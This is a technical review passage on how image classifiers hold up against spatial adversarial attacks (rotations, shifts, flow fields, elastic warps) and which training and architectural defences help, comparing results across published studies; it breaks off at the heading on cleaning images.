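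Researchers who use Lp bounds reply that they never meant them as a model of human vision. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, calls the norm ball a "toy game" for basic research and says that the bound should be as large as possible while still preserving the class. On this view, the ball may leave out millions of similar images, provided that every image inside it has the same label as the one at the centre. Researchers can then test a model on any image in the ball without needing someone to label it.

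That is a fair defence of the norm ball as a test, but Gilmer and colleagues doubt that solving the toy problem helps with anything else. Researchers initially hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the best defences had optimised the metric directly and did not seem to withstand other threat models. Kang and colleagues also think that any single, easily defined type of perturbation is probably not enough. The argument has not displaced the norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) repeated the objection, again with a slight rotation as its example, but the leaderboard bounds that Bunzel listed in 2026 are still Lp bounds.

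The argument for small fixed limits also applies to warps. A two-degree limit on rotation excludes most harmless rotations, but rotations within it almost never change the correct label, and anyone can check whether an attack stays within it.

### Who would carry out the attack?

A flow-field attacker usually needs the model's gradients. Xiao and colleagues assume full access to the model, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The attacker also has to edit the image file with sub-pixel precision after the photo is taken. Attacks such as STBA don't need gradients but still need access to the file.

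An attacker with enough control to warp an image subtly could usually make a cruder change instead. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted can only make changes that nobody could notice, and the least restricted can submit any input. Others must preserve the content, avoid suspicion or deliver some payload. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which attackers had to make their changes indistinguishable from the original, and did not find a compelling example.

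Gilmer and colleagues did find attackers who use spatial changes, though not small ones. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the video or re-film a television screen to get past software that recognises copyrighted material. Viewers put up with the visible distortion, so the pirates can use any distortion that leaves the match watchable. Gilmer and colleagues also discuss the often-cited worry that someone could subtly alter a stop sign to make self-driving cars miss it. It would be easier to knock the sign over, which needs no knowledge of machine learning, and signs already fall over in the wind. A three-pixel limit fits neither case.

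Rotation-translation attacks are more plausible for an outsider, since ten random tries cause most of the drop in accuracy and the attacker needs only the model's predictions. Even ten tries may be too many, because a social media site might ban a user after the first prohibited upload, as Gilmer and colleagues note.

The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, leaves images unchanged. The attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Based on the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, this would take about 21 images on average after ordinary training and about 8 after adversarial training, so by this measure adversarial training made the model less secure.

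Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this point in a dissent printed in the paper. He argues that for security the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He would weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison under pixel noise, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

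Small rotations are a serious weakness by Goodfellow's criteria, because finding them takes neither expertise nor access to the model. An ordinary user can also trigger the same error by accident, by holding a phone at an angle. For such accidents, the relevant figure is the error rate over the tilts that occur in practice. The accuracy that Engstrom and colleagues measured under one random transformation is a better guide to this rate than their grid-search result, although real camera tilts are not uniformly distributed between −30 and 30 degrees.

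Worst-case testing is useful even when nobody is attacking. If a model is right at every angle in a range, it is right for any mixture of tilts within that range, so a tester doesn't need to know how people hold their phones. But a model that is wrong at one grid point out of 775 can still almost never err in practice.

Rotations and shifts are therefore better treated as a reliability problem than as a security problem, while large crops and re-filmed screens are a real security problem that small perturbation budgets leave out. Flow fields fit neither category well. Lenses and heat haze bend images smoothly, but not in the way that would most confuse a particular network. The better reason to study flow fields is that they expose errors, which Gilmer and colleagues agree are worth removing even when no attacker would bother to look for them.

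Gilmer and colleagues suggest measuring progress without relying on a single distance. Researchers would collect several families of changes that clearly preserve an image's content, train a defence on some of them, and test it on the others.

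## Do models trained against pixel noise withstand small warps?

Training a network against pixel noise does not make it reliably robust to warps. Depending on the attack, published results range from almost total failure of the noise-trained network to warps that succeed barely more often than noise does. The noise-trained network does clearly worse than an ordinary one only on MNIST, when the attacker may shift the digits. Elsewhere, noise training makes little difference or helps somewhat.

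Four groups provide most of the evidence. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid of rotations and translations, Xiao and colleagues stAdv, Alaifari and colleagues ADef, and Kang and colleagues the elastic attack with a blurred field. Their numbers measure different things, so the table gives the limit and the denominator for each.

| Attack and dataset | Limit on the attacker | What the figure counts | Ordinary training | Noise training |
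|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift, MNIST | 30 degrees and 3 pixels | accuracy on all test images | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| Rotation and shift, CIFAR-10 | 30 degrees and 3 pixels | accuracy on all test images | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Elastic warp, ImageNet | a fixed medium strength | accuracy on all test images | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| stAdv, MNIST | a smoothness penalty only | success rate, denominator not stated | 99.95% to 100% | 28% to 50% |
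| stAdv, CIFAR-10 | a smoothness penalty only | success rate, denominator not stated | 98.8% and 99.6% | 30% to 49% |
| ADef, MNIST | 3 pixels, checked after the search | success rate on correctly classified images | 99.5% and 99.9% | 6.7% and 20.4% |

In the first three rows a higher figure is better for the defender, and in the last three a lower one is.

### Shifts break the MNIST network, but rotations don't

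Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained against pixel noise, similar to those of Mądry and colleagues, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. The table lists their results by type of transformation and search.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 58.3% |
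| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 51.2% | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.8% | 81.2% | 62.7% | 33.2% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8% | 34.1% | 66.2% | 59.0% |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0% | 72.0% | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| Grid, both | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

Training against pixel noise made the MNIST network much less tolerant of shifts. Under the worst shift of up to three pixels, accuracy is 89.8% after ordinary training and 34.1% after noise training. Under rotations alone, the two networks are within about a point of each other. Under the worst combination of rotation and shift in the grid, the noise-trained network classifies about 1.2% of the 10,000 test digits correctly.

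Engstrom and colleagues don't say why shifts do so much damage, but two guesses can be partly tested with their figures. The first is that perhaps a noise-trained network handles blurred strokes badly, since the shift grid moves in steps of 1.5 pixels and interpolation blurs some of the images. But rotations blur the strokes too, and they did no extra harm. The second is that MNIST training never shows the network a shifted digit. Ordinary CIFAR-10 training includes random crops, which move the object around the frame, and without them the ordinary network's accuracy under shifts drops from 66.2% to 46.1%. Noise training might therefore be harmful mainly where nothing else in the training teaches tolerance of shifts. Nobody seems to have checked this by adding crops to noise training on MNIST.

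On CIFAR-10 the noise-trained network does slightly worse than the ordinary one under shifts alone and rotations alone. It does only 3.2 points better under the grid that combines them (last row), where both networks misclassify almost every image. It also starts 12 points lower on untouched images. Engstrom and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal", which fits the CIFAR-10 result better than the MNIST one.

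The choice of search matters even more here than it did for ordinary networks, because gradient ascent alone gives a misleading comparison on both datasets. On MNIST, the noise-trained network comes out slightly ahead under gradient ascent, at 81.2% against 79.8%, but its accuracy collapses under grid search. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network looks far worse than the ordinary one under gradient ascent, but the two are about equally bad under grid search. This is probably because noise training smooths the loss, which makes the gradient a better guide to the worst rotation.

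### stAdv was probably a transfer test

Xiao and colleagues trained each of three small MNIST networks (A, B and C) and two CIFAR-10 networks against pixel noise in three ways, which gave 15 defended networks. The first method used images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. The second, ensemble adversarial training, also used noise computed on other networks. The third was PGD training. The noise bounds were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

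stAdv fooled these networks on 28% to 50% of images. FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), both of which add noise, reached at most 9% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. Training against the stronger noise attack didn't help against warps. Averaged over the five architectures, stAdv's success rate was about 38% after FGSM training, 38% after ensemble training and 41% after PGD training.

These rates are hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues write that they generated the examples with full access and then tested the defences "against these samples", and that they made the examples against networks A, B and C. This seems to mean that they computed the warps on the undefended networks and then showed the same images to the defended versions. That would be a transfer attack, which does not use the defended network's gradients.

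The noise results fit this reading. The wide CIFAR-10 network came from the published code of Mądry and colleagues, whose own PGD-trained network lost more than 41 points of accuracy to a direct PGD attack with the same bound. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 14.9% for FGSM and 13.9% for C&W against their PGD-trained version. Some gap is expected, because FGSM is weaker than PGD and attacks aimed at one particular wrong label succeed less often. But C&W is a strong attack, and those causes alone probably wouldn't produce its threefold gap.

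If the warps were transferred from another network, 28% to 50% is a lower bound on the damage that warps can do. stAdv stops pushing toward the wrong label once that label's score ties for the highest, so its images lie just past the decision boundary of the network it attacked, and a slightly different network may well classify them correctly. A direct attack would probably succeed far more often, because stAdv has no fixed limit on displacement and could use a rougher warp where a smooth one fails. These results therefore show that noise training leaves many of the errors that warps cause in undefended networks, but they don't measure how well a defended network withstands a direct attack.

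### Why did ADef mostly fail against noise-trained networks?

Alaifari and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained against pixel noise held up well against small warps. They trained two networks against PGD noise and separate copies against ADef warps, then attacked all four with both methods. The PGD attack used 40 steps and a noise bound of 0.3.

| Network | Trained against | Accuracy on untouched images | Success rate of PGD | Success rate of ADef |
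|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | PGD | 98.36% | 5.81% | 6.67% |
| MNIST-A | ADef | 98.95% | 100% | 54.16% |
| MNIST-B | PGD | 98.74% | 5.84% | 20.35% |
| MNIST-B | ADef | 98.79% | 100% | 45.07% |

Training against pixel noise raised accuracy under ADef, measured over all test images, from below 1% to about 92% for MNIST-A and 79% for MNIST-B. It also protected the networks against ADef better than training on ADef did.

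That last comparison probably has more to do with ADef as a training method than with noise training. ADef stops at the first misclassification, so it trains the network on images that have barely crossed the decision boundary, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss in the whole ball. Alaifari and colleagues call the result remarkable but say that similar tests on ImageNet are needed to make it more conclusive.

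The conflict with stAdv is smaller than it looks, because MNIST-B has the same layers as network C in the tests by Xiao and colleagues (two convolutional layers with 128 and 64 filters, then a layer of 128 units). After PGD training, stAdv fooled that design on 28.1% of images and ADef on 20.4%. ADef's lower rate of 6.7% comes from the other network. Architecture alone can therefore change ADef's success rate threefold, and an average over two small networks would not be very informative.

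The conflict with the rotation-translation grid results is harder to explain. Of the grid's 25 shifts, 13 move the image by no more than three pixels in total, which is within ADef's limit. If MNIST-A were as vulnerable to shifts as Engstrom and colleagues' network, warps within that limit would fool it on many more than 6.7% of images. Either the two networks differ a great deal or ADef missed most of the warps that would fool MNIST-A.

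ADef is a weak search for testing defended networks. It follows a linear approximation from the original image, with no random restarts. On MNIST it blurs the flow field by only half a pixel, so each part of a stroke moves largely according to its own gradient, and the search isn't particularly likely to find a shift of the whole digit. Its ability to fool nearly every undefended network doesn't show that it is strong enough to test defended ones.

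The three-pixel limit could also affect the results, because Alaifari and colleagues apply it only after the search, so a warp that fools the network but exceeds the limit counts as a failed attack. The limit is not tight, though, since fooling the undefended networks took a warp of little more than a pixel on average. Alaifari and colleagues plotted how far ADef had moved the pixels in each test and judged that, of the adversarially trained networks, only the PGD-trained MNIST-A was truly robust.

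Networks trained against noise on MNIST can also learn a shortcut that could keep ADef from finding their weaknesses. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so a network can cancel noise by treating dark greys as black and light greys as white. Mądry and colleagues found thresholding filters like this in the first layer of their noise-trained MNIST network, whose design MNIST-A follows. Alaifari and colleagues do not report whether MNIST-A learned such filters.

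Suppose the threshold is at 0.5. If a sharp edge between 0 and 1 moves by 0.3 pixel, one pixel changes to 0.3, and the network still treats it as black. The warp has no effect, and the gradient there is zero or close to it. This affects ADef in a particular way. The total length of its step is the score gap divided by the length of the derivative $D$:

$$\|f\|_2 = \frac{|h(x)|}{\|D\|_2}.$$

ADef takes long steps when the derivative is small, so on a flat network it can overshoot the three-pixel limit. The result then counts as a success for the defence.

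The other experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Gradient ascent left the noise-trained MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues at 81.2% accuracy, while grid search, which doesn't use gradients, left it at 1.2%. But the ordinary network also had a large gap between the two attacks, so flat regions aren't unique to noise training. On the design that the two flow-field studies share, stAdv warps that were probably computed on an undefended network did at least as well as a direct attack with ADef. An attacker with the gradients should normally do better than one without them, and misleading gradients are a common cause when that doesn't happen. But this comparison is loose, because stAdv had no limit on displacement.

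Some of the resistance is probably real. On MNIST, noise of up to 0.3 includes every change that a 0.3-pixel shift makes to an edge between black and white. On CIFAR-10, the bound of 8/255 covers a shift of only 0.03 pixel, about a tenth as far. Sun, Li and Lin also found that accuracy against flow-field attacks rose as noise training grew stronger, and not only on MNIST, which supports a real effect.

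A simple, direct test would be to run the grid of shifts, limited to three pixels, on PGD-trained copies of MNIST-A and MNIST-B. If accuracy stayed near 92% and 79%, the resistance to ADef would be genuine, at least for shifts.

### Elastic warps on ImageNet

The largest comparison is ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that Kang and colleagues built to test models against attacks they had not trained on. In the 2020 version, they trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of eight attacks at one of several strengths. Their score for one attack, called UAR, is

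$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

The numerator sums the accuracy of model $M$ at six strengths of attack $A$. The denominator sums the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ achieved at each strength. A score of 100 means the model does as well as one trained against $A$.

A network trained on L2 noise seemed to defend well against weak elastic warps, but its robustness disappeared at large strengths. Testing at six strengths therefore matters, because testing only at a small strength would have suggested that noise training transfers to elastic warps, while testing only at a large one would have suggested that it doesn't.

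More noise training did not keep improving robustness to the other attacks. The table gives the UAR of L-infinity-trained models against the L-infinity attack and their average UAR over six unfamiliar attacks, including the elastic warp.

| L-infinity bound in training | Score against L-infinity noise | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
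| 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

L2 training did better, with an average of 50.7, though that average also covers simulated fog, snow and other changes that move no pixels. Kang and colleagues say that L2 training substantially improved the elastic score.

The 2023 revision gives elastic accuracy directly, on all 1,000 classes. It replaces the six attacks with eight, chosen from nineteen, and reports average accuracy over the eight at medium strength. A human study checked that images at this strength keep their meaning. The elastic warp is the only one of the eight from earlier work. CutMix, in the second row, is an ordinary training technique that pastes a patch of one training image into another.

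| Network | Training | Untouched images | L-infinity noise, 4/255 | Elastic warp | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 17.9% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity noise, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2 noise, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L-infinity noise | 76.1% | 58.0% | 23.8% | 22.3% |
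| ViT-base | L-infinity noise | 76.8% | 57.1% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Swin-base | ordinary | 85.3% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 15.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | ordinary | 86.3% | 0.0% | 42.5% | 17.7% |

Among the ResNet-50s, noise training raises elastic accuracy from 4.4% to about 12%, but it lowers accuracy on untouched images by 20 points or more. CutMix raises elastic accuracy further without that loss. Newer architectures withstand elastic warps better still without any noise training. ConvNeXt-V2-huge gets 42.5% under the warp and 0% under the noise, while the noise-trained ConvNeXt-base gets 23.8% and 58.0%, so a model can resist warps without resisting noise.

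It is harder to say whether noise training helps or hurts the newer designs, because the comparison includes no ordinary ConvNeXt-base or ViT-base, and ConvNeXt-V2-huge is a much larger network. The 42.5% and 23.8% could differ because of size, architecture or training.

Kang and colleagues recommend L2 noise over L-infinity noise as a baseline, but on ResNet-50 its advantage does not come from resisting warps. The networks trained against L2 and L-infinity noise score 11.9% and 11.8% under the elastic attack. The whole difference in their averages comes from the JPEG attack, which adds noise to the compressed form of the image. Under that attack, the L2 network scores 39.7% and the L-infinity network 6.9%. Without it, the averages would be 10.2% and 10.4%.

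Glitch, another of the eight attacks, also moves pixels. It greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. Under this attack, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training has 0.4% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for CutMix and 14.4% for L-infinity training. L-infinity training helps more against Glitch than against elastic warps, but the greying could account for some of the difference.

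### Tests of newer models

The 2023 table appears to be the most recent broad comparison of noise-trained and ordinary classifiers under a warp. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses stAdv and elastic warps, but it studies how to add robustness to new attacks over time. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested transformers against the worst shift in a grid, but to compare downsampling designs, not the effect of noise training.

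No one seems to have published a test of the strongest current noise-trained models under stAdv, an elastic attack or a rotation-translation grid. Robust accuracy against noise on CIFAR-10 has risen a great deal since 2017, but Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid on an older kind of noise-trained network. Testing 775 transformations on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 7.75 million forward passes and no gradients, so compute is unlikely to be the obstacle.

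## What makes a classifier withstand rotations and warps?

Training against pixel noise gives a network almost no protection against the full grid of rotations and shifts, so a defence against spatial attacks has to address movement directly. The most effective defences train the network on transformed images. With the best of them, Engstrom and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under their grid attack from 2.8% to 82%. There is less evidence on defences against flow fields and elastic warps, and it covers smaller displacements or warps that were not optimised to fool the network.

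### One random transformation, or the worst of ten

The simplest defence is random augmentation, which rotates and shifts each image by a random amount within the attacker's range at every training step. Worst-of-10 training runs the worst-of-10 attack on each image and trains on the result. Engstrom and colleagues trained models with both methods, using either the attacker's range (rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 10% of the image's size) or a wider one (40 degrees and 13%). They attacked every model with the same 775-point grid.

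| Training | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, untouched | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Random, attacker's range | 95.8% | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Random, wider range | 97.0% | 88.8% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 33.9% |
| Worst-of-10, attacker's range | 97.3% | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 97.9% | 91.0% | 71.2% | 74.6% | 50.2% |

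Training with random rotations and translations is nearly enough to make a classifier robust to them on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy under attack by 56 points, and worst-of-10 training, which uses the highest-loss of 10 random transformations of each image, adds another ten. On ImageNet, random augmentation raises accuracy under attack by less than three points and lowers clean accuracy by ten, while worst-of-10 training gains 21 points under attack without lowering clean accuracy.

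The training set-up may partly explain the poor ImageNet result. Under shifts alone, the augmented network scored 45.7%, against 60.4% for the ordinary one. A network that Engstrom and colleagues trained without the usual random crops scored almost the same as the augmented one, 45.2%. So the random rotations and shifts may have replaced the crops instead of adding to them, which would make augmentation look weaker than it is. On images padded with black, augmentation raised grid accuracy on ImageNet from 15.4% to 28.5%.

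A network trained with augmentation also adapts to the kind of border it sees in training, as the drop from 59.9% to 40.6% under mirrored borders showed. Engstrom and colleagues easily remedied this by choosing between black and mirrored borders at random for each training image. Their CIFAR-10 network then scored 57.0% against a grid search with black borders and 52.6% against one with mirrored borders.

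Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as ordinary training, because each step runs the network forwards ten times and backwards once, instead of once each way. By the same count, searching the whole grid at every step would take nearly 400 times as long.

### Why a crude search is good enough for training

Ten random draws approximate the true worst case poorly, as the attacks on ordinary networks showed. They still work in training because training revisits each image many times, with new draws each time.

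Suppose 5% of the allowed transformations of a training image fool the network. Random augmentation then trains on a fooling transformation in 5% of its visits to that image, and worst-of-10 does so in about 40%. In a typical CIFAR-10 run by Yang and colleagues, with 80,000 steps of 64 images, the trainer visits each of the 50,000 training images about 102 times. Worst-of-10 therefore tries more than 1,000 transformations of each image, compared with 775 on the grid. The network changes during training, so this is not the same as a grid search, but worst-of-10 will probably find an error that persists from one visit to the next at some point in the run.

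Engstrom and colleagues conjecture that a more reliable search would improve the results further. Yang and colleagues found that increasing the number of draws from one to ten helped a great deal, but a further increase to twenty helped little and made training take about three times as long.

They also trained networks on rotations and shifts found by five steps of gradient ascent. This search is much too weak for testing, since on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even 200 steps lowered an ordinary network's accuracy only about as much as one random draw. As a training method, it did better than worst-of-k, even with twenty draws, for a similar amount of computation. Engstrom and colleagues had blamed weak gradient search for the modest gains that Kanbak and colleagues got from fine-tuning on ManiFool's transformations. Yang and colleagues' result makes that explanation less convincing.

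### Voting over several copies

A network that withstands most transformations still fails at scattered angles. At test time, Engstrom and colleagues therefore have the network classify several copies of the image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image's size. They then use the most common label as the prediction.

Voting amplifies the network's majority prediction across the transformed copies, whether that prediction is right or wrong. With eleven votes, and assuming all the wrong ones agree on a single label, the vote is right about 99% of the time if the network is right on 80% of nearby transformations, but only about 25% of the time if it is right on 40%.

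This explains why voting suits networks that are already fairly robust. Voting raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's grid accuracy only from 2.8% to 7.9% and cut its clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%. It lowered the ordinary MNIST network's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. On the CIFAR-10 network given worst-of-10 training over the wider range, voting raised grid accuracy from 71.2% to 81.5% and clean accuracy from 91.0% to 93.4%. The best ImageNet result, 56.5%, came from voting on the worst-of-10 network trained on the attacker's own range, though clean accuracy fell by about a point.

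Each vote needs a forward pass, so eleven votes take eleven times as much computation as one. If the program draws new random copies at each grid point, the attacker also gets 775 chances for the combined vote to be wrong. A combined vote that is right 99.9% of the time would survive all 775 on only about 46% of images. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from using too few votes, and adding more might remove them.

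### Penalising predictions that change

Worst-of-10 training raises the score of the correct label on a badly transformed image, but it never compares that image with the original. Yang and colleagues add a penalty that does. In one version, the network $f$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in G^x}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x'\in G^x} D_{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $G^x$ is the set of allowed transformations of $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(p,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, measures how far one list of label probabilities is from another. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 90% on the upright photograph and 60% on a tilted copy, with "cat" taking the rest, both answers are correct but the divergence is 0.31. It is zero only when the two lists are identical.

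Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect no loss of clean accuracy. Suppose the images fall into separate sets, each holding the tilted and shifted versions of one picture, and the correct label has the same probabilities throughout a set. The best prediction for one image is then the best for its whole set, so a classifier can give the same answer across the set (that is, be invariant) without losing accuracy on the untouched image. The most robust classifier is therefore also the most accurate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a class of functions that includes every invariant classifier. If the data also contain every version of each picture, then, under a mild condition on the loss, the most accurate classifier must be invariant.

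The proof requires disjoint sets, so it does not extend to balls of pixel noise, which overlap. In practice, ranges of rotation overlap too. A photograph already tilted by 20 degrees and rotated by another 30 ends up at 50, which may be outside the set that the theorem assumes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell where an image lies in its set, so they search a fixed range around each image, which gives an upper bound on the loss in the theorem.

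The table shows their results for a ResNet-32, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | SVHN, untouched | SVHN, grid | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random transformations | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Random transformations with the penalty | 96.2% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst-of-10 | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
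| Worst-of-10 with the penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Gradient search with a similar penalty | 96.1% | 92.4% | 90.0% | 78.9% |

Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 removes about a fifth of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 and a quarter on SVHN. The third row may matter more to anyone short of computing power, because a single random transformation with the penalty matches worst-of-10 without it and requires no search.

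The clean accuracies fit the theory on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10. House numbers appear at many angles, so tolerance of tilt also helps on the untouched test images. Objects in CIFAR-10 are mostly upright, and the penalty lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points compared with worst-of-10 alone. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, but it makes the theorem less reassuring. The grid accuracies are also slightly optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its grid accuracy on the test images. The gain held over a wide range of values of $\lambda$, so this choice probably contributed little to it.

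### Penalising the flow gradient

For flow fields, Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*, replace the search with a penalty on the gradient itself. If $v$ is the flow field and $v_0$ the field that moves nothing, the loss changes under a small warp by approximately

$$|\Delta L| \approx |\nabla_{v_0}L\cdot(v-v_0)| \le \|\nabla_{v_0}L\|_2\,\|v-v_0\|_2.$$

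A small gradient therefore means that no small warp can raise the loss much. The trainer minimises $L + \lambda\|\nabla_{v_0}L\|_2^2$.

An older method penalises the gradient with respect to the pixel values, even in flat regions where a small warp changes nothing. In the five-pixel row that illustrated ADef, the two flat end pixels account for 32 of the 41 units of squared sensitivity, so they would make up most of the older penalty but none of the flow penalty. Xia and Li prove that the flow gradient gives the tighter bound on the damage from a warp.

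They trained two network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies of a ResNet-18. The bounded attack takes 20 gradient steps within a flow budget of 0.01. The other two attacks use a soft penalty with a fixed weight, and the last one in the table works without gradients.

| Training | Untouched | Bounded flow field | stAdv | Gradient-free flow field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
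| Ordinary | 91.0% | 7.2% | 14.9% | 5.8% |
| Pixel noise, 8/255 | 80.7% | 61.3% | 42.1% | 35.7% |
| Pixel-gradient penalty (λ = 7000) | 81.8% | 48.5% | 27.8% | 24.8% |
| Bounded flow fields | 83.7% | 67.9% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
| Flow-gradient penalty (λ = 400) | 83.0% | 58.6% | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| Flow fields and flow-gradient penalty (λ = 400) | 82.8% | 68.9% | 76.3% | 64.7% |

Training on flow fields works best against the kind of attack used in training, which Xia and Li attribute to overfitting. The flow-gradient penalty works better against stAdv, and combining the two works best against all three attacks.

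The warps in the bounded test are tiny. If the budget uses PyTorch's usual resampling coordinates, which run from −1 to 1 across the image, 0.01 is 0.16 pixel on a 32-pixel image. A shift that small stays within the 8/255 noise bound wherever neighbouring values differ by less than about 0.2, so it is unsurprising that noise training helps so much. The penalty also rests on a linear approximation, which gives little information about warps of several pixels, and all four attacks that Xia and Li used were small flow fields like these.

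The stAdv column probably overstates the defences' robustness as well. On five of the six networks in the table, the gradient-free attack did more damage than stAdv, although an attacker with gradients should do at least as well. Xia and Li ran stAdv with plain gradient descent instead of the L-BFGS solver that Xiao and colleagues used, so it may not have found the most damaging warp. The 76.3% for the combined method is therefore best read as an upper bound on its robustness.

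### Building tolerance into the network

Some designs try to make the network tolerant without showing it more images. Most of them rely on equivariance. A layer $\Phi$ is equivariant to a transformation $T$ if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way:

$$\Phi(Tx) = T'\,\Phi(x).$$

If $T'$ changes nothing, the layer is invariant. An ordinary convolution is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts because shifting the image by one pixel shifts the feature map by one pixel, except at the borders.

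Downsampling breaks this property. Keeping every second value of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives all zeros, but after a shift of one pixel it gives all ones. Anti-aliased downsampling blurs the row first. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, every value away from the ends becomes 0.5, so the shift no longer changes the result there. The blur also discards fine detail that the classifier might have used. Even the exactly invariant scheme that Michaeli and Soudry tested lost some accuracy under half-pixel shifts.

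Rotation-equivariant networks apply the same principle to rotations. Yang and colleagues tested G-ResNet44, which is equivariant to 90-degree rotations, reflections and shifts. After ordinary training, it scored 16.9% on CIFAR-10 under the grid attack, compared with 9.5% for the ResNet-32. Its symmetry doesn't cover the attacker's rotations, which are at most 30 degrees. With random rotations added to training, it scored 71.6% and the ResNet-32 scored 58.3%, though G-ResNet44 also has more layers. Two other designs, which learn to estimate and undo a transformation, scored 84.2% and 79.3% on SVHN with rotated training images, compared with 82.6% for the plain network.

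A plain network trained with random transformations and the penalty matched or beat all three specialised designs. Yang and colleagues left training the specialised networks with the penalty to future work, so their results favour changing the training over changing the architecture but don't rule out a benefit from doing both.

Gulshad, Sosnovik and Smeulders (2021), in *Built-in Elastic Transformations for Improved Robustness*, put elastic warps inside the network. Applying a filter to a warped image gives the same result as applying a suitably altered filter to the original. They therefore warp the filters and keep the strongest response at each position:

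$$\max\big(\beta_0\,\Phi(x,\kappa),\; \beta_1\,\Phi(x,T_1[\kappa]),\;\dots,\;\beta_n\,\Phi(x,T_n[\kappa])\big).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the ordinary filter, each $T_i$ rotates or scales it slightly, and the weights $\beta_i$ are learned. Training starts with $\beta_0 = 1$ and every other $\beta_i = 0$. The program builds each filter from fixed smooth functions, so it can warp those functions once and use the same learned coefficients for every copy of the filter.

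On CIFAR-10, using elastic filters in the first layer of a ResNet-152 raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 94.5%. Accuracy also rose under two strengths of elastic distortion that were not optimised against the network, from 87.2% to 90.1% and from 82.2% to 85.6%.

Most of that gain comes from higher clean accuracy. The standard network loses 5.3 and 10.3 points from its own clean accuracy on the two distortions, and the network with elastic filters loses 4.4 and 9.0. Random elastic augmentation did better on the distorted images, with 90.9% and 88.3%, and lost only 1.2 and 3.8 points, but it didn't improve clean accuracy. Gulshad and colleagues chose their filter settings by accuracy on the clean test images, so the two-point gain in clean accuracy is somewhat optimistic. An adversarial warp would be a much harder test than either distortion.

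### Cleaning the image first

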